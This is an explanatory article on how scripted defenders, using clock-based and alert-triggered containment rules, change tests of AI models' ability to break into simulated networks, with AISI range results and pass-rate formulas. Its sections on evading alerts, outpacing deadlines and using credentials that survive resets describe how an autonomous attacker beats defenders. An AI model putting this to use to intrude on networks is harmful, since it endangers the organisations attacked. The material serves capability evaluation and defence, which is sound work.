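# Clock-based and alert-triggered containment rules in tests of AI intrusion ability

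## How AI intrusion tests work and what a scripted defender adds

Clock-based and alert-triggered containment rules are two ways to automate the defender in a test of how well an AI system can break into a computer network. Containment means taking a machine or an account away from the attacker, usually by disconnecting the machine from the network or by wiping and rebuilding it. A clock-based rule triggers containment at a fixed time after the attack begins, whatever the attacker has done, while an alert-triggered rule triggers it only after security software has flagged something suspicious.

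Governments and AI developers run these tests to find out how much damage a model could do if misused. Much of the best-known evidence comes from undefended networks, and in 2026 several of the people who produce it said the tests needed to include defended ones.

### What happens in a run

The tests take place in a cyber range, a simulated network of real or virtual machines where attacks can run safely. *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes ranges that combine physical and virtual equipment and reproduce web pages, email and background traffic.

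Ranges grew out of a simpler kind of test, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the attacker must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. Grading is easy because a program only has to check the string. But the result is all or nothing, and the network around the server is usually tiny. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, moved on to building its own ranges. Its designers wanted Windows machines as well as Linux ones, separate network segments, false leads, and monitoring tools that would show whether the attacker had tripped them.

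A run normally starts with a foothold, meaning the attacker already controls one machine or at least has a connection into the network. AISI's ranges assume a foothold because, according to Ghanem, there are many ways to get in and the institute cares more about what a model can do afterwards. The attacker then moves between machines, collecting credentials (passwords or keys that give access to other machines), to reach a goal the designer set in advance, such as a protected file or an administrator's credential.

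The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a company network, shows how the scoring works. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four segments, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes a chain of 32 steps in 9 milestones, with credit for each milestone. Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes.

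Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole chain. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Both the completion count and the average are useful, because an average of 22 could come from a model that always stalls at the same place or from one that sometimes finishes and sometimes gets stuck early. Neither figure shows why a model stalls. AISI notes that it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

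This score doesn't account for elapsed time or the alarms a model would trigger. AISI plots steps completed against tokens used, so a model that takes a weekend scores the same as one that takes an afternoon if both complete the same number of steps with the same number of tokens. A model that would have set off forty alarms in a real company also gets the same credit as one that would have set off none.

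### A five-machine example

A much smaller network is enough to show what a defender changes. Suppose a company has five machines:

| Machine | Ordinary use | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | An employee's daily work | The foothold, and the only way in from outside |
| Admin workstation | The IT administrator's own computer | Holds a credential that opens other machines |
| File server | Shared documents | Holds notes on how the network fits together |
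| Directory server | Checks every login | Control of it means control of every account |
| Database server | Customer records | Holds the protected file, which is the goal |

The attacker begins on the laptop. It reads the shared documents, learns which computer the administrator uses, gets control of that computer and takes the credential. With the credential it logs in to the database server and copies the file. All its instructions pass through the laptop throughout, so if it loses the laptop it loses the network. (Real intruders often prepare a second way in. The example leaves that out.)

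Each machine runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs and users do, raises an alert when the activity looks suspicious, and can block a program or isolate the machine. The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that decides how to respond. Much of the team's work is ruling out false alarms. For example, an administrator who logs in to the database server at midnight to fix a fault may well trigger an alert, and somebody has to recognise that it is false before the company takes its own database offline.

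The defender has two main ways to take the laptop away from the attacker. Isolating it cuts it off from the network but leaves its contents, including the attacker's program, in place for investigators to examine later. Reimaging it means wiping it and restoring it from a clean copy. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host CM0027*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the steps in order: check that the copy is clean, wipe the machine securely, reinstall the system, and apply any missing patches. Reimaging removes the attacker's program and any evidence that nobody saved first, but it does not cancel a password the attacker has already copied.

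Incident responders usually treat isolating a machine and reimaging it as separate steps. In SecurityWeek's summary of CISA's playbooks, isolation belongs to the containment phase, and reimaging comes later, under eradication and recovery. The distinction matters less for an attacker in the middle of a run, which loses the machine either way, so "containment" in a range test can reasonably cover both.

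### Why testers want a defender in the range

When AISI published the Mythos Preview result, it acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. The institute therefore would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

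In an undefended version of the example five-machine network, the model can try a stolen password on every machine, fail on most of them, and lose nothing except tokens. It has no reason to be careful, so the tester can't tell whether it could be.

A second reason to add defences is that a test every strong model passes cannot rank strong models. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and the next set of results supported this. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. It called the simulated networks "small, undefended" and said that active defences were on the way.

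Active defenders were slow to appear in these tests. Ghanem had said in early 2025 that a model's ability to avoid detection by a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. In July 2026 AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties among the things its ranges lacked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that even Zero Energy, the far harder range that AISI reported on in December, had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre and no human or AI responder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

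Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, reached a similar view after an AI agent easily solved their capture-the-flag challenges. They had earlier given the challenges to people, who had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. Both novices and technically trained participants found the harder challenges very difficult. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total and with very little human guidance. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that useful assessments will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, an effect that a test without a defender leaves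 out.

They also say that tests with live opponents are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the outcome depends on how skilled the defenders are. The second problem is more awkward, because if a model beats one team and loses to another, the score reflects the teams' skill as much as the model's. A laboratory that wanted a reassuring result could get one by hiring skilled defenders.

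### What a script offers and what it gives up

A scripted defender is a program that takes defensive actions according to fixed rules, with no human or AI judgement during the test. It partly addresses both of RAND's concerns.

Cost is the simpler of the two. A scripted defender costs next to nothing to run again. AISI put a full 100-million-token run on one of its ranges at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs come to about $850, and ten shifts of professional analysts would very likely cost more than that. Analysts are also hard to get. Ghanem says good ranges are scarce because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks.

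A scripted defender also makes the test repeatable. A human team that has watched nine attacks on the same network knows where to look during the tenth, so the last model faces a harder test than the first. A script applies the same rules to every model. Another laboratory can also run the script on the same range and compare its figures with the original ones, which it could not do if the defenders were another laboratory's staff.

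Tests are harder to repeat, though, when the script depends on commercial EDR. Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, describe leading products in which autonomous AI components work alongside the customer's own rules and increasingly replace them. Such a product is in effect a second defender that the tester did not write, and its alerts may vary between runs even when the script that responds to them stays the same. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping the product's version and settings fixed, or by using simpler detection rules that anyone can read.

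The script has no judgement, so it isolates the laptop for a false alarm as readily as for a real intrusion. It also cannot adapt when the attacker changes its approach, look for a second way in, or decide that the database server deserves more attention than the laptop. A good analyst might do all of this and a tired one might miss the attack altogether, so the script represents neither very well. Beating it shows only that a model can beat one particular set of instructions.

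### The two rules

Those instructions can be very short. Here is a clock-based rule for the five-machine network, with a deadline, τ, of 60 minutes:

```
start the timer when the attacker gets the laptop
when the timer reaches τ = 60 minutes:
    isolate the laptop
```

And here is an alert-triggered rule, with a response delay, R, of 10 minutes to stand for the time a defender takes to react:

```
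when EDR on any of the five machines raises a high-severity alert:
    wait R = 10 minutes
    isolate the laptop
```

In both cases, the attacker passes if it copies the protected file before it loses the laptop. Both scripts take the same action on the same machine, so any difference between the results comes from the trigger. The scripts can isolate the laptop directly because the designer knows the attack starts there. A real SOC that received an alert from the database server would first have to trace the activity back to the laptop, and might isolate the wrong machine.

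Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" detection or a responding security team. "Outpace" seems to fit the 60-minute deadline, and "avoid" the alert-triggered rule. A model that sets off an alert in minute 5 and has the file by minute 45 beats the deadline, but under the alert-triggered rule it loses the laptop in minute 15. Another model that needs three hours and never sets off an alert misses the deadline but passes under the alert-triggered rule. The first model could be called fast and the second stealthy, though those labels may be too simple.

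A third model might set off its alert in minute 5 and have the file by minute 12. It would pass both tests without being stealthy. What, then, can a tester conclude about the attacker from a pass or a failure under either rule?

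## Clock-based rules and the measurement of speed

Under a clock-based rule, a pass shows only that the attacker reached its goal before the deadline. How well a pass measures speed depends on when the timer starts, which machines the attacker loses, whether the script acts once or repeatedly, and what the attacker keeps afterwards. These choices were built into the script in the five-machine example without comment.

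### Setting the clock

The 60-minute timer in the example starts when the attacker gains access to the laptop. A designer could instead start it at the beginning of the test, or when the attacker first does something on a company machine. Suppose a model takes 20 minutes to gain access to the laptop, spends 15 minutes planning without running anything there, and needs another 40 minutes to copy the file. Its time is 75 minutes from the start of the test, 55 from gaining access and 40 from its first action. It misses the 60-minute deadline if the timer starts with the test, and meets it under the other two rules.

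Starting the clock at the first action doesn't count planning time, which favors a language model that plans a lot. It also requires a sensor that detects the first action, so the rule begins to resemble an alert-triggered one. Starting at the foothold is easier in a test because the designer knows when the foothold happened, which a real company usually doesn't. If a company rebuilds the laptop every hour on the hour, an intruder who arrives at ten to the hour has ten minutes, and intruders who arrive at random moments have 30 minutes on average. A range that starts the timer at the foothold gives every attacker the full 60 minutes.

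Isolating the laptop ends the attack in the example only because all the attacker's instructions pass through it. An attacker that also controls the admin workstation, and can reach it from outside, loses much less. Rebuilding the machines one at a time leaves a similar gap, since the attacker can return to a rebuilt machine from one that has not been rebuilt yet. The script is certain to remove the attacker from the network only if it simultaneously resets every machine the attacker might control.

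The script could also reimage all five machines every hour and let the attacker try again, rather than isolate the laptop once. The designer then has to decide whether the attacker starts each hour with access to the laptop or must break in again, which would use up part of the hour.

### From a deadline to a pass rate

Take the simplest version, in which the script acts once and the action ends the run. The attacker passes if its completion time T, the time it would need if nothing interfered, is less than the deadline τ:

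```
pass if T < τ
```

T varies from run to run even for the same model on the same network. Suppose a model finishes eight of ten runs, in 35, 42, 50, 58, 66, 71, 90 and 120 minutes, and never finishes the other two. It passes 2 of the 10 runs with a 45-minute deadline, 4 with a 60-minute deadline and 8 with a three-hour deadline. The pass rate is the share of runs with T below τ, and it estimates F(τ), the probability that the attacker finishes within a window of length τ.

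The two runs that never finish count as failures at every deadline, so F(τ) mixes ability with speed:

```
F(τ) = (chance of finishing at all) × (chance of beating τ, given that it finishes)
```

With a 60-minute deadline, the example model scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A slower model that always finishes, but finishes within the hour in only 40% of runs, gets the same score. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 attempts, so it could not have scored above 30% on those runs under any deadline.

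A tester doesn't need to run this version of the script. If the attacker doesn't know about the deadline, it behaves the same way up to τ as it would on an undefended network, so the tester can let every run finish, record the times, and apply any deadline afterwards. A single fixed cut-off saves the hours after τ, but it gives the tester no information beyond what a good log of an undefended test would contain.

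### Repeated resets

Now suppose the script resets the whole network at the end of every window and nothing carries over. The attacker starts again each time with the same chance, F(τ), of finishing. Its chance of failing in one window is 1 − F(τ). If the windows are independent, its chance of failing in all n of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, so

```
chance of at least one success in n windows = 1 − (1 − F(τ))^n
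```

With F(τ) = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An attacker with a 10% chance of succeeding in a single window will probably succeed within ten. After 20 windows, its chance is about 88%.

Shortening the window gives the attacker less time per attempt but more attempts. Ten hours contain ten one-hour windows or twenty half-hour ones, and the half-hour schedule is safer only if the attacker's chance per window falls below about 5.1%. It often will, because an attack with many steps takes some minimum time. If the window is shorter than that, the chance of success per window, F(τ), is zero, and repeated attempts don't help. But if most successes come early in the hour, for example from a lucky guess in the first few minutes, halving the window may increase the attacker's overall chance of success.

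The formula also assumes that each window gives the attacker an independent 10% chance, but the 10% could instead come from differences between networks. If one network in ten has a flaw that the model always finds quickly, and the other nine have none that it ever finds, the pass rate across networks is still 10%. Ten resets of a randomly chosen network would then still leave the attacker with a 10% chance, not 65%. A tester could find out which case applies by running the model repeatedly on the same network.

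### What survives a reset

Carry-over pushes the result the other way. Reimaging does not cancel a stolen password, so consider an attacker in the five-machine network that needs 45 minutes to get the administrator's credential and 30 minutes to use it. T is 75 minutes. With a clean reset every 60 minutes it never succeeds: F(60) is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of windows. If the stolen credential still works after the reset, the attacker spends the first window getting it, returns in the second, and has the file 90 minutes after it began. (This assumes that the script hands back the laptop at once.)

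More generally, suppose an attack consists of stages that take s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k, and that getting back in takes r. With clean resets, the attacker needs

```
s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_k < τ
```

But if the product of each finished stage survives, it is enough that

```
r + s < τ   for every single stage s
```

The deadline now tests the longest stage instead of the whole attack, so a slow attacker can pass if its work divides into short pieces and it gets enough windows.

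Partial carry-over falls between these two cases. Suppose knowledge from earlier windows raises the chance of success from 10% in the first window to 20%, 30% and 40% in the next three. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over the four windows is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), or about 70%. If nothing carried over and the chance stayed at 10% in each window, it would be about 34%.

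Sperisen and colleagues report something similar from RAND's capture-the-flag tests, where one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on a target. They warn that agents may be able to exploit partly patched systems, or systems where an earlier incident was never fully resolved, faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. The observation shows that an attacker can benefit from what another attacker left behind, but it does not measure carry-over under a clock-based rule, because nobody had reset the target on a schedule.

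A defender can deal with stolen credentials by changing every password and key at each reset, and with access to other machines by resetting them all together. The attacker's notes are harder to deal with because they are stored on the attacker's own equipment, so reimaging the defender's machines does not erase them. A language model's notes can include which computer the administrator uses, which passwords failed, and where the protected file is. A tester can remove the notes by starting a new copy of the model with an empty memory for each window, but the test then represents ten attackers who each try once, and they would probably do worse than one attacker who tries for ten hours.

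### Where scheduled resets come from

Engineers were rebuilding machines on a timer long before AI attackers were a concern. In the early 2000s, Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University proposed self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT), which assumes that some break-ins will go unnoticed. A SCIT system keeps several copies of a server. While one copy handles requests, the system restores another from a clean image, and the two swap on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. The time a copy spends online is its exposure time, which corresponds to τ in a repeating clock-based rule.

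SCIT suits servers that handle short, separate requests, such as web servers. A database is harder to rotate because its contents have to survive the swap, and anything an attacker has written into them survives too. The clean image contains the same flaws as the copy it replaces, so an attacker who got in once can get in again. SCIT limits the time the attacker has after each entry.

Proactive recovery, a related idea from research on fault-tolerant computing, addresses carry-over more directly. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, 2002) describes a service that runs as several replicas, which vote on each result. The service stays correct as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty or under an attacker's control. With four replicas, it can tolerate one compromised replica but not two. An attacker could compromise one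 replica this month and another the next, so each replica periodically restarts from clean code, even when it shows no sign of trouble. The system can then survive any number of compromises over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within any one "window of vulnerability".

Recovering replicas in this design also replace the secret keys they use to prove their identity, so an attacker cannot keep impersonating a replica with a stolen key. The length of the window depends on both how often the replicas restart and how often the keys change. A range designer who reimages machines every hour but leaves passwords valid for the whole run has copied the restarts but not the key changes.

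The closest precedent in attack simulation is not purely clock-based. Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021 as a simplified network model in which researchers could train attackers by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score). One of its built-in defenders scans a set number of randomly chosen machines at fixed intervals, counted in simulation steps. If the attacker controls a scanned machine, the defender detects this with a fixed probability and, when it does, reimages the machine, which stays out of use for several steps. The attacker keeps any credentials it has already collected.

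Suppose this defender scans one of five machines, chosen at random, every ten steps and notices an intruder 60% of the time. Each machine the attacker controls then has a 12% chance of being caught at each scan (0.2 × 0.6), and lasts about 83 steps on average. The schedule is fixed but the moment of loss is random, so the attacker faces something like a deadline it cannot know in advance. Calling this "detection" is a little misleading, because the 60% is the same for a careful attacker and a reckless one. An attacker trained against this defender therefore has a reason to finish quickly and to spread to other machines, but no reason to be quiet.

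### Three deadlines on Zero Energy

Clock-based rules can be applied to completion times from AISI's Zero Energy range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, each model started on a Linux machine with a network connection but no login credentials, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's built-in Administrator account without being told how.

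GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its fastest was 5 hours 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. A script that cut the attacker off after 4, 24 or 72 hours would have produced roughly the following scores:

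| Deadline | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0 of 12 | Very probably 0 of 11 | 0 |
| 24 hours | At least 6 of 12 | At most 5 of 11 | 0 |
| 72 hours | At least 7 of 12 | At least 6 of 11 | 0 |
| None | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 0 |

With a 4-hour deadline, a model that always breaks into the network gets the same score as one that never does. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that the network was safe from all three.

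A result of 0 of 12 is weak evidence even about what a model can do in four hours. A model with a true 5% chance of finishing in that time would score 0 of 12 more than half the time. If the defender reset the network every four hours for a week, with nothing carried over, that model would have 42 attempts and about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Twelve runs are too few to establish that the true chance is zero, though it may well be if the attack cannot be completed that quickly.

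The 24-hour deadline is the most useful of the three for comparing the two Astra models because it falls between their medians, but how well it separates them is uncertain. The medians show only that at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs beat 24 hours and that fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's did. The counts could be 12 of 12 against 0 of 11, or 6 of 12 against 5 of 11, and the second difference would be hard to tell from chance. The full list of completion times would give the actual counts.

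At 72 hours both models pass more often than not. (GPT-6.2 Astra's sixth and seventh fastest runs average 15.4 hours, and neither took less than 5.3, so the seventh took at most 25.5.) This deadline clearly separates both models from GPT-5.6 Sol but may not separate them from each other. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If the fault occurred at hour 30, for example, the run definitely failed the 24-hour deadline, but its result at 72 hours is unknown. Leaving the run out is reasonable when the question is whether the model can solve the range, but a tester who applies deadlines has to decide how to count it.

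All these scores rest on the assumption that containment at the deadline ends the attack. To end it on Zero Energy, the script would have to cut off the attacker's own Linux machine or every company machine the attacker held by then. If the script reset the machines every 24 hours but left stolen credentials working, GPT-6 Astra might still complete the attack, which takes it a median of 42.6 hours, over two or three windows.

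The times are specific to this range because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as an unintended start "from a position of assumed compromise". Although the clock nominally ran from the start of the test, it was therefore closer to one that runs from the foothold, and the 15.4 hours leave out some of the work of getting in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test an outside start and an inside start separately, which would give each stage its own completion time.

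Other features probably shortened the times. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which Thesis9 says both hinders and helps the attacker, who has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. However, AISI says that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the times reflect what the models can do without the restrictions public users face.

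Nobody responded to alerts from Zero Energy's endpoint protection, so the software affected a model's time only when it blocked something automatically. The range's completion times are therefore fairly good estimates of T.

### Whether the result is speed

A clock-based rule doesn't measure stealth, so an attacker that knows it faces one should stop being careful wherever care would slow it down. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) says that agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages that let AI agents carry out intrusions, sacrifice stealth for speed for now. These tools would do well against a deadline, but their scores wouldn't reflect their main weakness, which is their lack of stealth.

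"Speed" is a better label, provided testers specify what they are timing. Completion time measures the whole set-up, which includes the model, the number of copies running, the tools they use and the computers that serve the model. Changing any of the last three can change the score even if the model stays the same.

Parallel copies have the largest effect. If k copies attack separately in the same window, and each has an independent chance F(τ) of finishing, the chance that at least one succeeds is

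```
1 − (1 − F(τ))^k
```

This is the formula for repeated resets, with copies in place of windows. If ten copies each have a 10% chance of succeeding before the first deadline, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Based on the Zero Energy results, an operator who started 12 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra at once and stopped them all when the first one finished would have waited 5 hours 18 minutes instead of a typical 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50, so running 12 copies for that long would cost around $600. Under a six-hour deadline, the group would pass and most single copies would fail. These estimates are rough because 12 attackers on one network could get in each other's way, or could share what they find and go even faster.

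The length of a run also depends on serving speed, the rate at which the model's computers produce text, and on the speed of the tools. The model spends part of a run producing text and part waiting for a scan to finish, a program to run or a remote machine to answer. Suppose a 15.4-hour run consists of 60% text production and 40% waiting. Doubling the serving speed would cut the run to about 10.8 hours, enough to turn a fail into a pass at a 12-hour deadline. Doubling the speed of the tools instead would cut it only to about 12.3 hours, which would still be a fail.

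GPT-6 Astra took about 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra at the median and cost about 2.6 times as much ($429 against $168). If the two models cost about the same per token, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster mostly because it did less work to reach the goal, and faster serving explains little of the gap. If their prices per token differ much, this conclusion doesn't follow.

Test conditions can also affect measured speed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. The median and fastest times imply that the 12 runs took at least 124 hours in total. Four days have only 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped, and runs that share computers can slow each other down. Measuring time in tokens or agent steps would avoid this problem, but it would also hide the advantage of an attacker with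 faster hardware.

The headline figure of five hours comes from the best of twelve runs. Some coverage compared it with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, but Thesis9 objects that this compares building the test with passing it. Zero Energy has no published human completion time, so its results support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster than GPT-6 Astra, but do not show how much faster it is than a person.

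A deadline also limits effort, and such limits change more than measured speed. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, and even how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example, because AISI notes that it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Its score of zero could mean that it cannot do the task or that it is too slow for the budget it had, and a shorter deadline would make those explanations harder to tell apart. The two Astra models are easier to compare because both solved the range in every completed run, so a difference between their scores at 24 hours would come from how long they took.

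## Alert-triggered rules and the measurement of stealth

Under an alert-triggered rule, the attacker still faces a deadline, but the timing depends largely on its own behaviour. The attacker can pass by being quiet or by being quick, and the result also depends on the software that raises the alerts.

### From an action to an alert

For example, the attacker in the five-machine network might use the administrator's stolen credential to log in to the database server twenty minutes into the run. That login leads to containment only if a chain of events follows.

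The EDR software on the database server has to record the login, and the record has to match a detection rule, perhaps one that looks for administrator accounts on servers at unusual hours. A match produces an alert with a severity rating, and the example script acts only on high-severity alerts. If the product rates this alert medium, the script does nothing unless the product links it to other alerts about the same account (correlation) and raises the group to high severity. A high-severity alert starts the response delay, and the script isolates the laptop ten minutes later.

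Suppose the software records 90% of actions like this one, has a matching rule for half of those it records, and rates 40% of the matches as high severity. Each action then has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% chance of triggering containment. If the tester lets the script act on alerts of any severity, the chance rises to 45%, and the attacker looks much less stealthy without changing its behavior.

Having rules for only half of attackers' techniques is realistic. Prinos and Brush cite research from 2024 in which the rule sets of three security products covered about 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. Even a product with a rule for a technique could miss a real attack that used it.

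Alerts can also arrive late. In Prinos and Brush's tests, the times Microsoft's software reported for two protective rules differed from the times of the attacker's matching actions by a median of 8 to 24 minutes. The software reports such events at most once an hour for each process. This lag can be longer than the example's response delay, so the first alert time, A, must be the time the script receives the alert.

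### The chance of passing

If the first containment ends the attempt, the attacker passes when it finishes before the response delay, R, has run out after the first alert that counts:

```
pass if T < A + R
```

To turn this into a probability, a tester needs some idea of when alerts fire. The simplest assumption is that they arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then exp(−λt). An alert in the last R hours of the attack comes too late to matter, so

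```
chance of passing = 1                    if T ≤ R
chance of passing = exp(−λ(T − R))       if T > R
```

GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours. With a response delay of half an hour, only alerts in the first 14.9 hours count. If the model raised one alert every ten hours on average (λ = 0.1), it would pass with probability exp(−1.49), or about 0.23. At one alert every hundred hours (λ = 0.01), the figure is about 0.86. These alert rates are invented, but they allow a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, whose median was 42.6 hours, and with a hypothetical attack that takes 20 minutes:

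| Alert rate | 20-minute attack | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 100% | 23% | 1.5% |
| One per 100 hours | 100% | 86% | 66% |

Every attacker in a given row raises alerts at the same rate, so differences in how often they pass do not reflect differences in stealth. In the first row, GPT-6.2 Astra passes about 15 times as often as GPT-6 Astra only because it finishes sooner. To pass as often, GPT-6 Astra would have to raise alerts at roughly a third of the row's rate.

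An attack that finishes within R needs no stealth to pass, so the 20-minute attack could trigger every alert and still pass. One could reasonably define stealth as raising fewer alerts in total, which would make a short attack stealthier, but a pass would still not show that the attack had raised few alerts.

R can be long in practice. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed four years of network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and its reports on successful attacks. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server there at 03:42. The break-in itself triggered no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server began contacting large numbers of outside machines, and more than a thousand further alerts followed. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11.

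Here A was two minutes and R was almost three and a half hours. This very noisy attacker could have achieved any goal that took less time than that. The example script, with its ten-minute delay, would have isolated the server at 03:54. Lengthening R gives more credit for speed. Setting R to zero removes the free period, but a short attack still has an advantage.

### When the first containment does not end the attack

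The formula underestimates the chance of passing for an attacker that has prepared a second way in. If the script has to remove the attacker twice, the attacker passes as long as no more than one alert fires in the period that counts. With 1.49 alerts expected, and assuming that getting back in takes no time, the chance of that is exp(−1.49) × (1 + 1.49), or about 56%, compared with 23% for an attacker that loses everything at the first containment. Both attackers raise alerts equally often, so the higher score comes from persistence.

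*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in CybORG, a simulator for training automated defenders. The attacker begins with full control of one employee's machine, and the defender can never remove it from there. The defender takes one action per turn. It can monitor the whole network, examine one machine closely, plant decoys, remove an attacker that does not yet have full control of a machine, or restore the machine completely. Restoring always works, except on that first machine, but the defender loses one point each time it does so. It loses ten points each time the attacker disrupts the operational server.

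CybORG's simple "react" defenders are alert-triggered scripts. They monitor until the simulator reports suspicious activity on a machine, clean or restore that machine, and go back to monitoring. This kind of defence can be weak. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) tested several defenders against B-line, an attacker that takes the shortest path to the critical servers. A scripted defender that only monitored allowed an average of 964 successful disruptions per episode. CybORG's own scripted Restore defender allowed 837, only 13% fewer. Three defenders trained by reinforcement learning allowed 99, 29 and 2.

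B-line takes the direct route and has no special means of hiding, so its success against Restore is little evidence of stealth. It probably kept returning from a foothold that the defender could not remove, faster than a script limited to one action per turn could clean up. With the same attacker on the same network, replacing Restore with the best of the trained defenders cut the number of disruptions by more than 99%.

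### When slowing down helps

A constant alert rate per hour fits some kinds of detection, such as an hourly scan of every machine for unfamiliar programs. An attacker that takes twice as long goes through twice as many scans, so slowing down only makes it more likely to be detected.

Other rules count events. The first alert in the November 2021 attack fired because the server had contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. Suppose a similar rule fires at more than 30 connections in a minute, and the attacker needs to make 300. If it makes them in five minutes, it averages 60 a minute and is certain to set off the alert. Spreading them evenly over 15 minutes avoids the alert, but the extra ten minutes might make the attacker fail under a clock-based rule.

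Many detections depend on what an action is rather than how often it happens. If an attack takes 200 actions and each has a 0.5% chance of raising an alert, the chance of raising none is 0.995^200, or about 37%, whether the attack lasts two hours or twenty.

With a response delay, slowing down slightly lowers the attacker's chance of passing. Over two hours, the attacker performs 100 actions per hour, so 50 of them fall in the final half-hour, when an alert comes too late. Only the other 150 can lead to containment in time, and the attacker passes 47% of the time. Over twenty hours, only five actions fall in the final half-hour, and the attacker passes 38% of the time.

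An attacker can also become quieter by choosing a different action that happens to take longer. The latest CybORG competition includes this choice. In an example run from CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, the simulated attacker takes one turn to find out what services a machine offers if it works aggressively, and five if it works stealthily. If the slower version of every action cut the chance of an alert from 0.5% to 0.1%, the chance of completing 200 actions silently would rise from 37% to 82%, and the attack would take five times as long. Pausing between the original actions for the same total time would leave the chance at 37%.

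The effect of slowing down therefore depends on the mix of detection rules in the range. A careful, slow model would look stealthy against rules that mostly count events, but could do worse than a hasty one against hourly scans. If the tester doesn't publish the rules, readers can't tell which of these effects occurred.

### Stealth against a particular detector

Of the 11 successful attacks at the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert. In one of these, an attacker used a compromised account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. The mining was not subtle, but the SOC had no rule for it. The team wrote one afterwards, and an alert fired when an internal account was later used for mining, so much the same behaviour became detectable because the defender had changed its rules.

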